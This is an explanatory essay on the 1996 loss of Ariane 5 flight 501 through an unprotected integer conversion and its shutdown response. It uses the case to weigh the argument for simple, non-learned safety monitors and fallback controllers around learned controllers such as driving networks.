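# The unprotected conversion on Ariane 5 and the case for non-learned safety layers around learned controllers

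## Background: overflow, protective checks and learned controllers

The unprotected conversion on Ariane 5 was an instruction in the rocket's inertial reference system (SRI, from the French), the unit that measured the launcher's attitude and movement. The instruction converted a number from a large storage format to a small one without checking whether it would fit. On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, the number did not fit, and the launcher veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency (ESA) summary of the inquiry.

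People who work on AI safety often cite the Ariane 5 accident to argue that when a trained neural network controls a machine, simple, separately verified software should surround the network and be able to overrule it. Whether the accident supports that conclusion depends on how a check works in detail and on how closely a trained network resembles Ariane 5's 1996 software.

### Numbers too large for their format

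A computer stores a number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits can form 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 different patterns. In a signed integer format, half of these represent negative numbers and one represents zero, so a 16-bit signed integer can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The number in the SRI was originally in a 64-bit floating-point format, which stores a set of digits together with an exponent and can therefore hold far larger values.

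When a program converts 40,000 into a 16-bit signed integer, the value may wrap round. The machine then keeps the lowest sixteen bits, 1001110001000000, and reads them by the signed convention, in which the leading bit counts for −32,768. The result is 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, a large number with the wrong sign, and nothing flags the error. The machine may instead clamp the value at the limit and store 32,767, which is too small by 7,233 but has the right sign. Or it may raise an exception, in which case it produces no number, interrupts the normal sequence of instructions and jumps to the code the designers have set aside for errors.

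What happens when a number doesn't fit its new format is a matter of convention, and the convention can differ within a single language. *Casting*, a page of the Rust programming language's documentation, gives examples. Converting the integer 1,000 to an unsigned 8-bit format, which holds 0 to 255, wraps it round to 232, while converting the floating-point number 300.0 to the same format clamps it to 255. By the same rules, 40,000 converted to a signed 16-bit format would become −25,536 if it started as an integer and 32,767 if it started as a floating-point number.

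The SRI's software was written in Ada. According to *Suppressing Checks* in the Ada Reference Manual, a program checks conditions as it runs, such as whether a value lies within the range of its type, and raises an exception if a check fails. Programmers can let the compiler omit a check for efficiency. If the error then occurs, the manual calls the execution "erroneous", meaning that the language no longer defines what the program will do.

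The exception on Ariane 5 was called an Operand Error. Mike Silva, in a post to an Ada newsgroup, traced the term to a processor manual, where it covers a value "too large for the integer format". If the SRI used Motorola chips, as he had seen reported, the hardware raised the exception and Ada's own checks weren't involved. A newsgroup post is weak evidence, but whether the hardware or Ada raised the exception, the computer detected that the number was too large, even though the conversion was unprotected.

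### Condition, detection and response

A protective check is code or hardware that tests for a dangerous condition and triggers a preset response. It has three parts, which can fail separately. The condition is what should raise concern, such as a value above 32,767. Detection is how the machine establishes, at that moment, that the condition holds. The response is what the machine then does.

In the SRI, the condition was exact and detection worked, but the response was the problem. For every kind of exception, the specification required the system to report the failure, store its context in memory and shut the processor down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the exception as "detected, but inappropriately handled". Protecting the conversion would have meant handling the oversized number at the conversion itself, so that it never reached that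 general rule.

A response to a fault that is safe in one machine can be disastrous in another. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe two long-established examples of protective equipment: the trip systems that shut down nuclear reactors, and railway signalling that sets its signals to "stop" when it detects a failure. Stopping a train makes it safe, but a navigation unit that stops in flight leaves the rocket without attitude data.

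Some conditions are also harder to specify than others. "Greater than 32,767" is already complete, but "too close to a pedestrian" requires a distance, probably one that varies with speed, and a way to recognise pedestrians. Recognising pedestrians is a hard problem, and engineers now mostly use neural networks for it.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, either on data or by trial and error, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that its designers wrote. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a learned controller that steers cars as part of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software for many production vehicles. One neural network reduces camera images to a compact set of features. A second takes the last two seconds of those features and outputs a desired curvature and acceleration. In the version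 on the road, the networks control the steering directly, while a conventional cruise-control program handles speed. The networks learned to stay in lane without a hand-written rule, by imitating human driving in simulators built from real footage.

A learned controller can also act without moving anything physical. A language model becomes such a controller when a program runs the commands in the text it writes. For example, a model asked to repair a fault in a company's code might write commands to open files, change a database or send a message. The program runs them and returns the results, and the model writes the next command. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) treats both language-model planners and control policies trained by trial and error as unverified sources of proposed actions.

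Engineers can inspect conventional source code in a way that they cannot inspect learned controllers. The SRI's engineers analysed every operation in its code that might raise an exception and found that operations on seven variables could lead to an Operand Error. They drew a wrong conclusion about one of the seven, but each variable had a name, a physical meaning and a place in the code.

A trained network consists mainly of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs as they pass from layer to layer. Anyone who has the file can read each weight exactly, but the file contains no line that handles fog and no variable called "lane". The openpilot networks do output lane lines and road edges, but only for display, not for steering. In many networks each unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, so it works like an if-statement whose condition no programmer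 wrote. The smallest steering network that Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) examined in *Testing Between the Test Cases* has 5,152 such units, which allows up to 2<sup>5,152</sup> combinations of on and off.

It would be wrong to conclude that weights reveal nothing. Ghalan and colleagues used a method called bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs, pushes it through the layers by arithmetic and arrives at a range that the output cannot leave. They rendered the same stretch of simulated road in clear weather and in a degraded condition such as fog, and described everything between the two pictures by a single dial *s*:

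x(s) = x<sub>clear</sub> + s (x<sub>fog</sub> − x<sub>clear</sub>), with s between 0 and 1.

The method then bounds how far the steering can drift at every setting of the dial, including settings that no test drive visited. This matters because a network can pass at both ends and do worst somewhere in the middle. The guarantee covers only the disturbance that someone has described. It did not cover rain, because the simulator draws rain with a random element that two fixed pictures cannot capture. Verification also takes more computation as the network grows, and the researchers trained compact networks for the purpose. Winther and Fredriksen do not regard formal verification as practical for networks with large numbers of parameters, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (August 2026), a survey of driving systems, finds it still much less developed than benchmark testing.

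A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how it will behave as a controller. Goff and colleagues trained one steering policy purely on recorded human driving and two others in simulators, where the policy's steering affected the situations it faced next. The first policy had the lowest average error on recorded trips (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394). But when the policies steered a simulated car, it settled into a proper lane position in only 5 of 24 tests, while the other two did so in all 24. Small errors had carried it into positions that its training data did not contain. There would have been no obvious way to foresee this by reading the weights.

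### Monitors, fallbacks and layers

One way around the difficulty is to guard against the network's unsafe behaviour without explaining how the network works. A safety monitor is a component that watches a system at run time and checks whether a stated safety property is about to be broken. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) use the long-established Simplex architecture to combine the two around a neural network that they treat as untrustworthy by definition. The monitor and its response together form a safety layer. An alarm alone does not qualify, because the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also requires a backup and a switching condition.

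A safety layer can switch to a fallback or alter the network's command, ideally by no more than safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats both as forms of the same idea. Designers can have the monitor inspect each command before the machine carries it out, or have it watch the machine's state and intervene only when danger is near. Winther and Fredriksen note that watching the state leaves the network the most freedom, since the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment. The machine's state must then change slowly enough for the monitor to intervene in time.

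The openpilot system has a layer of the first sort. A separate device, the panda, sits between the computer that runs the networks and the car's own electronics. It forwards control messages only while a variable named "controls_allowed" is true, and pressing the brake pedal must always make that variable false at once. It also limits the messages themselves. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, steering at the permitted maximum must take 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on its blog, the company claims that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. That claim is limited, because the layer restrains how abruptly the car can leave its path, and a slow drift towards a barrier would satisfy all these limits. The driver, whose attention the design requires at all times, has to correct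 the drift. The driver's presence also makes "doing nothing" a safe response.

The panda is a non-learned layer because people wrote its conditions and responses, and it takes no information from the network. Layers can also be learned. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the rule for switching to the recovery controller was learned by trial and error, and in a flight simulator it outperformed a rule that engineers had designed by hand. Such a layer may work better on average, but it puts unreadable weights in the part of the system where the designer wanted certainty.

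Many safety layers combine learned and non-learned parts. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places five fixed, explicit rules after a driving network, four for speed and one for steering, and replaces any command that breaks a rule with the closest command that satisfies them all. However, the rules rely on the driving network's own outputs for information about the road, so if the network fails to detect a car, the rules may not account for it either. It is therefore useful to check whether each part of a safety layer is learned, as well as the layer as a whole.

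### The argument from Ariane 5

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Engineers left a protective check out of a component that Ariane 5 took over from Ariane 4.
2. The omission destroyed the rocket.
3. People understand learned components less well than the Ariane engineers understood that software.
4. Learned components should therefore run inside simple, verified, non-learned checks.

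The first step is documented, while the second is partly documented and partly inferred. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board lists the missing protection among the primary technical causes, but it also states that the Operand Error "in itself did not cause the mission to fail" and calls the decision to stop the processor fatal. The missing protection was therefore a necessary cause of the rocket's loss, but not the only one.

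The third step is a factual comparison, and the evidence supports it if "understanding" a component means, as it does here, being able to list the ways it can fail. Ghalan and colleagues remark that the best-performing driving networks are the least open to the sort of enumeration that safety standards expect. The step still needs some care, because the Ariane engineers had such a list and misjudged an entry on it.

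The fourth step is a recommendation, and no accident report could establish it alone. Others have argued for it without relying on Ariane. Winther and Fredriksen reach much the same conclusion from the cost of proving a network safe, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* explains its appeal to developers who update models often. If the safety case rests on the gate, they can retrain or replace the network behind it without repeating the safety argument. The same paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions this benefit depends on.

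The fourth step follows from the third only if four assumptions hold: somebody can state the dangerous conditions in advance, the monitor can detect them in time without relying on the component it guards, a safe response exists for the machine in question, and the added layer does not do more harm than it prevents. The first assumption is trivial for an integer conversion but not for driving, where keeping the check simple can limit the roads on which it works. Winther and Fredriksen, for example, propose that lane-keeping could do without AI if the road contained a radiating cable for the car to follow. A few lines of ordinary code would then suffice, but only on roads with the cable.

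## How Ariane 5 flight 501 was lost, and what had been decided about its checks

The first two steps of the argument are the historical claims that engineers left out a check and that the omission destroyed the rocket. The main evidence for both is the report that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board issued on 19 July 1996. ESA and the French space agency, CNES, had set up the nine-member Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, in the days after the accident. Search teams recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savannah east of the launch pad. Investigators read data about the failure from the units' memories, compared it with the source code and reproduced the chain of events in simulation, using the rocket's actual trajectory. The Board regards the technical sequence as "established beyond reasonable doubt". Its published report contains less about who argued for which decision,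 and the finer technical detail is in a second report with restricted circulation.

### From ignition to break-up

Each SRI contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated angles and velocities from their readings. This computer sent the results over a shared data line, the databus, to the on-board computer, which steered the launcher by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the Vulcain main engine. One SRI was active while the other ran alongside it on standby, and the on-board computer was to switch to the standby unit immediately if the active one failed.

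The Board counts time from H0, the command to ignite the main engine, which came at 09:33:59 local time.

| Time from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The SRIs enter flight mode, and a 50-second period of continued alignment begins |
| about 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The standby unit, SRI 1, stops |
| about 0.05 s later | The active unit, SRI 2, stops |
| from about 37 s | The nozzles swing to full deflection and the launcher veers |
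| about 39 s | The launcher breaks up and destroys itself at an altitude of about 4 km |

The flight was ordinary until the units stopped. In February 1997, de Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's Ariane Department reported in *Ariane-5* that the launcher had been slightly slow, though within specification. After 30 seconds it was 100 metres lower than planned and flying at Mach 0.53, against a predicted 0.56. A normal Ariane 5 ascent was therefore enough to cause the overflow.

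The number that overflowed was the horizontal bias, or BH, an internal value that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. When BH rose above the largest value a 16-bit signed integer can hold, the conversion caused an Operand Error. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board who read both the source code and the machine code, explained the next steps in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He said the overflow set a flag named "operand error", which some later fault-detection logic treated as a sign of broken hardware. His account is better evidence that the hardware detected the overflow than Silva's newsgroup post is.

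The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. As it failed, the active unit put a diagnostic bit pattern on the databus, which the on-board computer read as flight data showing a large attitude deviation. The computer corrected for this by swinging the booster nozzles to their limit and, slightly later, the Vulcain nozzle too. The launcher turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. The rocket was carrying the four Cluster scientific satellites. Recovery teams found most of their parts, but de Dalmau and Gigou report that none could fly again.

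The misread diagnostics made the end violent, but the Board considers the loss of the mission inevitable from the moment the second SRI stopped. An SRI cannot simply restart in flight, because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after its processor has shut down.

### Why the alignment function was still running

The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. It was part of alignment, the process by which an SRI establishes which way is down and which way is north before a launch. The SRI does this by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation, on the assumption that the launcher is standing still at a known place. BH indicated how precise the alignment was. Once the launcher moves, the assumption is false, and the results are meaningless because the alignment function treats the movement as sensor error.

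The alignment kept running because of a countdown problem on earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before zero. Five seconds before zero, the launcher began certain operations that took several hours to reset. Controllers wanted to be able to resume quickly if they stopped the countdown between those two moments, because a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more and a short launch window might close in the meantime. The designers therefore kept the alignment going for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, the time the ground equipment needed to regain full control. The requirement was more than ten years old by 1996. According to the Board, controllers had used the feature once, on flight 33 in 1989.

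Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The programme kept it "for commonality reasons", which the Board takes to mean that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That view was reasonable, since any change to working software can introduce a fault. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before H0, so the alignment function was due to run until 47 seconds after H0, about 40 seconds into the flight. When BH overflowed, the function had roughly ten seconds left to run.

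Ariane 4 had also flown with the alignment function running for about 40 seconds, without trouble. But Ariane 5's high initial acceleration and different trajectory made its horizontal velocity build up five times as fast. The public report gives no values for BH, but an invented example shows how a fivefold increase can exceed a generous margin. Suppose that BH rises in proportion to horizontal velocity and that it peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4, about a quarter of the 32,767 limit. On Ariane 5 it would reach 40,000, well over the limit.

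### The decision about seven variables

Testing a number before converting it takes processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the SRI computer. People involved told the Board that this was why some conversions had no protection. The engineers had found seven variables at risk and protected four of them, and the Board saw this protection in the Ada code. They left the other three unprotected, including BH, because they concluded after further reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

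This method was reasonable, because checking a value that physics keeps within bounds uses processor time and achieves nothing. But those bounds depend on the vehicle and its trajectory, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. No one had fully understood, either, what values BH might take while the alignment software kept running after lift-off.

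The conclusion happened to be correct for Ariane 4, because BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of that launcher's flight, and the margin was adequate. Successful flights could therefore seem to confirm the reasoning, although they tested it only on Ariane 4 trajectories.

The Board stresses that project partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave the conversion unprotected. The popular account in *a bug and a crash* correctly gives their reasoning, that the figure would never be large enough to cause trouble, but misleadingly attributes the decision to "the programmers". The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the SRI's requirements and specification. The Board considers this even more important, but doesn't explain why they agreed to it. As a result, the supplier could meet every requirement in the specification without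 finding out how large BH would become on the new launcher.

An outside reviewer would have struggled to spot the problem. The source code protected some conversions but not comparable ones nearby, and it contained no direct reference to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project had so much documentation that the assumption was, in the Board's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately", from external review. The Board later recommended that justification documents receive the same attention as code, and that reviewers examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone had verified it.

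### Did anyone remove a check?

Nobody turned off overflow checking for Ariane 5, although many people believe that somebody removed or disabled an existing check. The conversion fell under the default treatment of exceptions, which assumed a hardware problem, as the first reply to a question by Helou Neto (2011) pointed out. The question's title, *How would Ariane 5 have behaved if overflow checking were not turned off?*, reflects the mistaken belief, which dates back at least to October 1996. That month, Robert Eachus wrote in an Ada newsgroup that management, to preserve a 20% margin of processor time, "took out checks" that would be vital on Ariane 5.

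In the Board's account, engineers added protection to four variables and omitted it from the others because they decided it was unnecessary. They made this decision while designing software that both launchers used, and the Ariane 5 unit was practically the same as the one then flying on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. The Board also attributes Ariane 4's clean record only to its trajectory, which kept BH below the limit. If the Ariane 4 software had contained a guard that the Ariane 5 version lacked, the guard would have been an obvious part of that explanation, and its removal would have been a central finding.

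An account from O'Halloran, a member of the Board, seems to contradict this. Welcome to the Jungle reports, from its interview with him, that the organisation that wrote the software first included a guard against such a value, then removed it to reduce the load on the processor. It quotes him directly on the consequence of "removing that seemingly innocuous condition". He had examined the code, so his recollection deserves some weight. The accounts may still be compatible. The article does not date the removal, so the guard could have been in an early draft and been removed before the software ever flew on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 would then still have inherited an unprotected conversion.

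Another part of the interview is harder to reconcile with the official report. O'Halloran described the SRI as "redeveloped" from its Ariane 4 form, so a check could have been removed specifically for Ariane 5. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) also points out that a paper by O'Halloran contains relevant information missing from the public report. Where the interview and the report conflict, the report is still the better authority. Nine people, including O'Halloran, produced it within weeks of the accident with the code and documents at hand, whereas the interview appeared 24 years later and gives the key claim mostly in a journalist's paraphrase. On the Board's evidence, nobody removed or disabled a check for Ariane 5. The conversion had never been protected in service, and it was reused unprotected on Ariane 5, which had a different flight envelope (the range of speeds and accelerations that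 a vehicle goes through).

"Turned off" is also wrong because the computer detected the overflow and responded as specified. Vinzent Hoefler, another participant in the newsgroup thread, expected that enabling the compiler's checks would have changed nothing, because the specification would have required the same shutdown. He also said of the engineers' reasoning about BH that "the proof was just for the wrong engine". "Proof" overstates an argument that used no trajectory data, but he had identified the mistake that became dangerous when the software was reused.

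### What the Board named as causes

The Board names the Operand Error and the missing protection as the primary technical causes, but it says the decision to stop the processor was what "finally proved fatal".

That decision came from the Ariane programme's habit of designing error handling for random hardware failures. If each of two units has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred million, so it makes sense to shut down a suspect unit and rely on the other. But this was a software error, and both SRIs ran the same code on measurements of the same flight, so the condition that stopped one was bound to stop the other. Engineers would call this a shared-cause failure, in which components fail together because of something they have in common. Neither SRI was physically faulty, and the Board describes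 the result as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

The supplier had followed its instructions. The shutdown rule applied equally to the calculations that guided the rocket and to an alignment routine that no longer served a purpose. The Board traced this to a wider view that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault, and had reason to believe that the same view prevailed elsewhere in Ariane 5's software. The Board preferred that engineers assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

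The formal statement of cause, which is broader than the account of the overflow, attributes the failure to "the complete loss of guidance and attitude information" 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, and that loss to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". This wording covers the shutdown rule as well as the unprotected conversion, since the rule was part of the specification. According to the statement, the programme's reviews and tests also did not include adequate analysis and testing of the SRI or of the complete flight control system, which could have detected the potential failure.

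There had been two good opportunities to expose the failure before the flight, and the first was in testing the SRI by itself. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to impose, but nobody ran it through the countdown and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. Although a test bench cannot reproduce a launcher's acceleration, it can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable supplies the rotation, and the Board is firm that such a test would have exposed the failure. The main reason nobody performed it was that the SRI specification did not contain the Ariane 5 trajectory. The specification also omitted the operating limits that followed from the way the software was written. Stating them would have revealed the mismatch on paper.

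The second opportunity was in testing the whole flight control system. Engineers ran many simulations of complete flights, with much of the real equipment connected, but software models stood in for the two SRIs. The project had originally planned to include the real electronics and software. It reversed the plan in 1992, for four reasons:

- the units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests;
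- the electronics producing the test signals could not match the precision that the navigation software required;
- simulating the failure of a unit requires a model, because real equipment cannot do it;
- the SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might cost further precision.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was mistaken, because a system test also has to establish that the equipment works in its new application. For that purpose, including the real unit would have been better, even with some loss of accuracy. The equipment tests ran the real software but not with the new trajectory, which was used in system simulations without that software. Simulations after the flight combined the two and reproduced the failure.

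### Recommendations and repairs

The Board made fourteen recommendations. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) announced on 11 September that ESA, CNES and the firms concerned had accepted all of them. De Dalmau and Gigou describe a plan of more than forty actions. Six of the recommendations directly concern checks and the conditions in which they must work.

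| Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommendation | Related action described by de Dalmau and Gigou |
|---|---|
| R1: switch off alignment immediately after lift-off, and run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it | Engineers suppressed alignment in flight, along with every other SRI function that the flight did not use |
| R2: build a test facility with as much real equipment as feasible, and run complete closed-loop tests with realistic inputs | The simulation facility gained connections for a real SRI processor and for a gyroscope platform on a turntable |
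| R3: do not allow any sensor to stop sending its best available data | Engineers changed exception handling to avoid a shutdown; if the processor stops anyway, values freeze at the last valid ones |
| R5: review all flight software, identify implicit assumptions about values, and verify the range of every variable | The programme began a critical reappraisal of all software, including a register of the flight conditions each item could tolerate |
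| R6: where feasible, confine an exception to the task in which it occurs, and devise backup capabilities | The programme reviewed how the launcher should manage double failures, including whether it could continue in a degraded mode |
| R10: include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | The test plan included running actual trajectories on the SRI electronics |

By mid-December 1996, engineers had coded and unit-tested the SRI changes but had not yet validated them in the complete system. The changes removed the unnecessary alignment calculation from flight and altered the response to exceptions. A new range check on BH does not appear among them, but it would have been of little use once alignment stopped at lift-off. The new exception handling also covered errors outside the original list of seven at-risk variables.

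In one of the changes, engineers masked underflows in the mathematical processor, so that a result too close to zero for its format would no longer interrupt the program. An underflow usually does little harm to a calculation, but under the old rule any exception could stop the unit. The engineers applied similar reasoning to the on-board computers, where an anomaly would no longer shut off the backup's processor.

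Before the accident, the programme treated the software inside a piece of equipment as part of the hardware, so the people responsible for the whole launcher knew too little about the software's detailed design or its effect on other software. After the accident, Aérospatiale, the industrial architect responsible for integrating the launcher, took on the formal role of "software architect". It had to approve the specifications of embedded software, take part in software reviews and verify what the software's use implied for the rest of the system. Outside software experts joined the reviews. In September 1996 ESA estimated the cost of the failure, up to the end of the launcher's qualification, at 288 million ECU, the accounting currency that preceded the euro.

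Meanwhile, the next launch slipped repeatedly. ESA first aimed for mid-April 1997. In March, ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) moved the target to mid-September to allow for extra work on operating margins and on flying with degraded equipment. Flight 502 took off on 30 October 1997, according to a retrospective by btw.media. The SRI failure did not recur, but excessive roll and an early shutdown of the main stage left the payloads in a lower orbit than planned. Flight 503 succeeded in October 1998. These flights are evidence that the repair as a whole worked, but they don't show how much was due to switching off alignment and how much to the new exception handling, because both changes were introduced together.

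## What the Ariane case implies for a separate safety monitor

Engineers made several changes to Ariane 5 after flight 501, and more than one would have prevented the accident by itself, so it is easy to draw almost any lesson from the case. In *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?*, Nuseibeh (1997) collected the explanations he heard from fellow researchers. Programming specialists blamed a badly handled exception, and design specialists blamed a system that allowed only for random hardware failures. Requirements specialists pointed to alignment code that no Ariane 5 requirement justified. Testers pointed to the missing tests, and management specialists to reviews that involved no outsiders. Nuseibeh considers all of these explanations valid.

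Different claims about what would have saved the rocket can all be right, because the accident needed several conditions at once. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the Ada language, remarked in the online debate that such a disaster is a chain of occurrences, and that fixing any one of them would have avoided it. Showing that a remedy would have saved the rocket is therefore weak support for it. A remedy deserves more credit if it would have worked without anyone suspecting the BH variable, because the next fault will probably involve something else.

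### A reuse error, a requirements error or a software error

*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) calls the accident a reuse specification error. Design by contract gives each piece of software a formal statement of what must be true before it runs (its precondition), what it then guarantees, and what always stays true. Jézéquel and Meyer propose the precondition "horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias" for the conversion that failed, written in Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer's company sells. They think contracts would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because reviewers would have compared every call with its precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 broke this one. They put less weight on checking the precondition in flight, and expected limits on processor time to rule that out.

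Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for military aircraft at Lockheed Martin, was not convinced. In a July 1997 draft of his reply, he says the review would have required someone to write the precondition correctly, and reviewers with the right expertise to read the code, pick out this precondition among all the others and know how Ariane 5 would fly. That last requirement was a serious obstacle because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's specification. Without it, tests with the contracts switched on would have used Ariane 4 data, which would never have violated the precondition.

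Even writing the precondition correctly is harder than it looks. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, notes that the proposed version has no lower limit, so −40,000 would pass and then overflow. There may also be a problem of scale. Airborne software often stretches the expected range of a quantity over all the values that sixteen bits allow. In Garlington's invented example the bias runs from −25 to 25, and a bias *x* becomes the integer

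n = 65,535 × (x + 25) / 50 − 32,768.

A bias of 20, Garlington's made-up maximum for Ariane 4, becomes 26,214 and fits. A bias of 30 would become about 39,300 and overflow, although 30 is far below 32,767. The correct limit in this example is 25, so a precondition that used 32,767 would not have caught this overflow. Another of Garlington's objections applies only to the web version of Jézéquel and Meyer's article, in which the conversion starts from an integer. In the printed version it starts from a floating-point number, as it did in the SRI.

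Garlington also thought that switching contracts on for tests and off for flight carried its own risk. The contract checks change a program's timing, so a test may miss timing faults in the version that flies. He had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with exceptions enabled but incorrect code with them suppressed.

Jézéquel answered that the article had never claimed contracts were sufficient or necessary. He wrote that the necessary step is to check a component's specification before reusing it. This claim is more modest than "probably", and the Board's findings support it. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits. A contract is one way to write such a declaration, though the Board did not ask for it to be in the code.

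Some of the supporting claims fit the Board's findings less well. An ordinary ground test would have exposed the problem, yet Jézéquel and Meyer excuse the testing on the ground that only a launch is fully realistic. The software consultant Tom DeMarco, in a letter appended to the web version of their paper, thought almost no defence except contracts would have been likely to catch it. The shutdown was the exception handling that the specification required, although Jézéquel and Meyer write that no handler caught the exception. That requirement weakens the case for checking contracts in flight, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and under the SRI's rule any exception stopped the processor.

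In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, rejects the description of the accident as a software error. He argues that the size of BH is a matter of physics, because it depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity. In his view, software engineers could not have guessed it, and whoever was responsible for the whole launcher should have told them. He points out that the flight would have failed in the same way if a chip had done the conversion with the same sixteen bits.

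After discussions with Ladkin, Le Lann later attributed the accident to a single cause. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he argues that nobody had specified that alignment must stop at lift-off, and that only an engineer who knew Ariane 5's technology could have done so. "Ariane 4.5" is an imaginary launcher that uses Ariane 5's technology but still needs alignment in flight.

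Le Lann is right about who had the missing knowledge, but he goes too far in claiming a single cause. The loss depended as much on the shutdown rule as on the decision to keep alignment running, and the rule did not follow from that decision. He also overstates his disagreement with the Board, whose findings include the missing trajectory data and whose recommendations cover system tests and cooperation between the partners.

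The dispute is partly about what to call the mistake. Since the SRI's hardware was sound, the mistake lay in the requirements or the design, and the range of BH on Ariane 5 belonged in the requirements. A note in the code could not have supplied that range, but it could have drawn a reviewer's attention to the unprotected conversion.

Nuseibeh's own explanation fits the facts well and does not depend on the label. The requirement for robust software conflicted with the requirement for spare processor time, and the engineers chose processor time. The decision became wrong when the requirements changed, and nobody reviewed it. Nuseibeh calls the original decision correct, which is slightly generous given how little analysis supported it.

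### Six possible fixes

The table compares six changes that people have proposed or that follow from the Board's account. The Board states that a test with the real trajectory would have exposed the fault, and that the SRIs could have kept supplying their best estimates. The other verdicts are inferences from its findings.

| Fix | Type | Would it have saved flight 501? | What engineers needed to know beforehand |
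|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp BH at its limit | Check, with a local response | Almost certainly | That BH could exceed the limit |
| Switch alignment off at lift-off | Removal of an unnecessary function | Yes | That Ariane 5 did not need alignment in flight |
| Keep sending best-effort data | Response | Very probably | That some software error was possible |
| Have the main computer reject implausible data | Check | No, though it might have delayed the break-up | How fast the launcher could physically turn |
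| Test the SRI with the real trajectory | Test | Yes, if engineers had then repaired the fault | The planned trajectory |
| Put different software in the standby unit | Diversity | Perhaps | That one program might contain an error |

Clamping would have left a wrong value in BH, but nothing in flight needed it. The Board describes BH only as an indicator of alignment precision. Le Lann instead describes it as a value that the on-board computer used to set the nozzles, in which case the computer would have steered the launcher with a false number after clamping. The Board's account is the better authority because the Board had examined the code.

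By the same reasoning, the launcher would probably have survived if nothing had detected the overflow. The number would have silently wrapped round to a negative one, and the alignment function would have produced one more meaningless result before switching off some ten seconds later. The overflow did harm only because of how the SRI responded to it, although silent wrapping would be unacceptable in a calculation that steers a rocket.

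Clamping BH alone would have left two other variables unprotected, and any other exception in the shared software could still have stopped both units.

Changing the response to the exception would have covered far more cases. The alignment routine raised the exception, so a rule that stopped only that routine would have let the SRI keep calculating attitude, whichever alignment variable had overflowed. Garlington pointed out in 1996 that the computer did raise an exception, and that the real question was whether to add a handler that could recover in flight. He said only that such a handler "might" have made a difference. In his later critique, he observes that the Board gives no method for calculating a best estimate, and that its solution could have hidden the random hardware faults that the shutdown rule was meant to catch. For example, a unit with a broken gyroscope might keep sending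 wrong angles while a healthy standby went unused. One alternative would be for the unit to mark its data as doubtful but keep transmitting. The main computer could then switch to the other unit if it was healthy, and otherwise keep using the doubtful data.

Testing with the real trajectory did not require anyone to suspect BH either. Garlington had high confidence in such a test because the overflow happened on a normal flight, without an earlier failure to trigger it, and because nobody could have overlooked a complete shutdown. Those features also limit what the example proves about testing, since the same test could easily miss a fault that needs a rare combination of events or makes the output slightly wrong.

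The effect of using different software in the standby unit is the hardest to judge. Le Lann wants the units to differ unless engineers can prove the design correct. But two teams writing separate programs for the SRI would have worked from the same specification, which kept alignment running after lift-off, left out the trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. They might also have faced the same numerical limit if, as O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle, the SRI put the value onto a 16-bit databus. Garlington refers to work by Leveson and Knight on errors that separately written versions of a program share.

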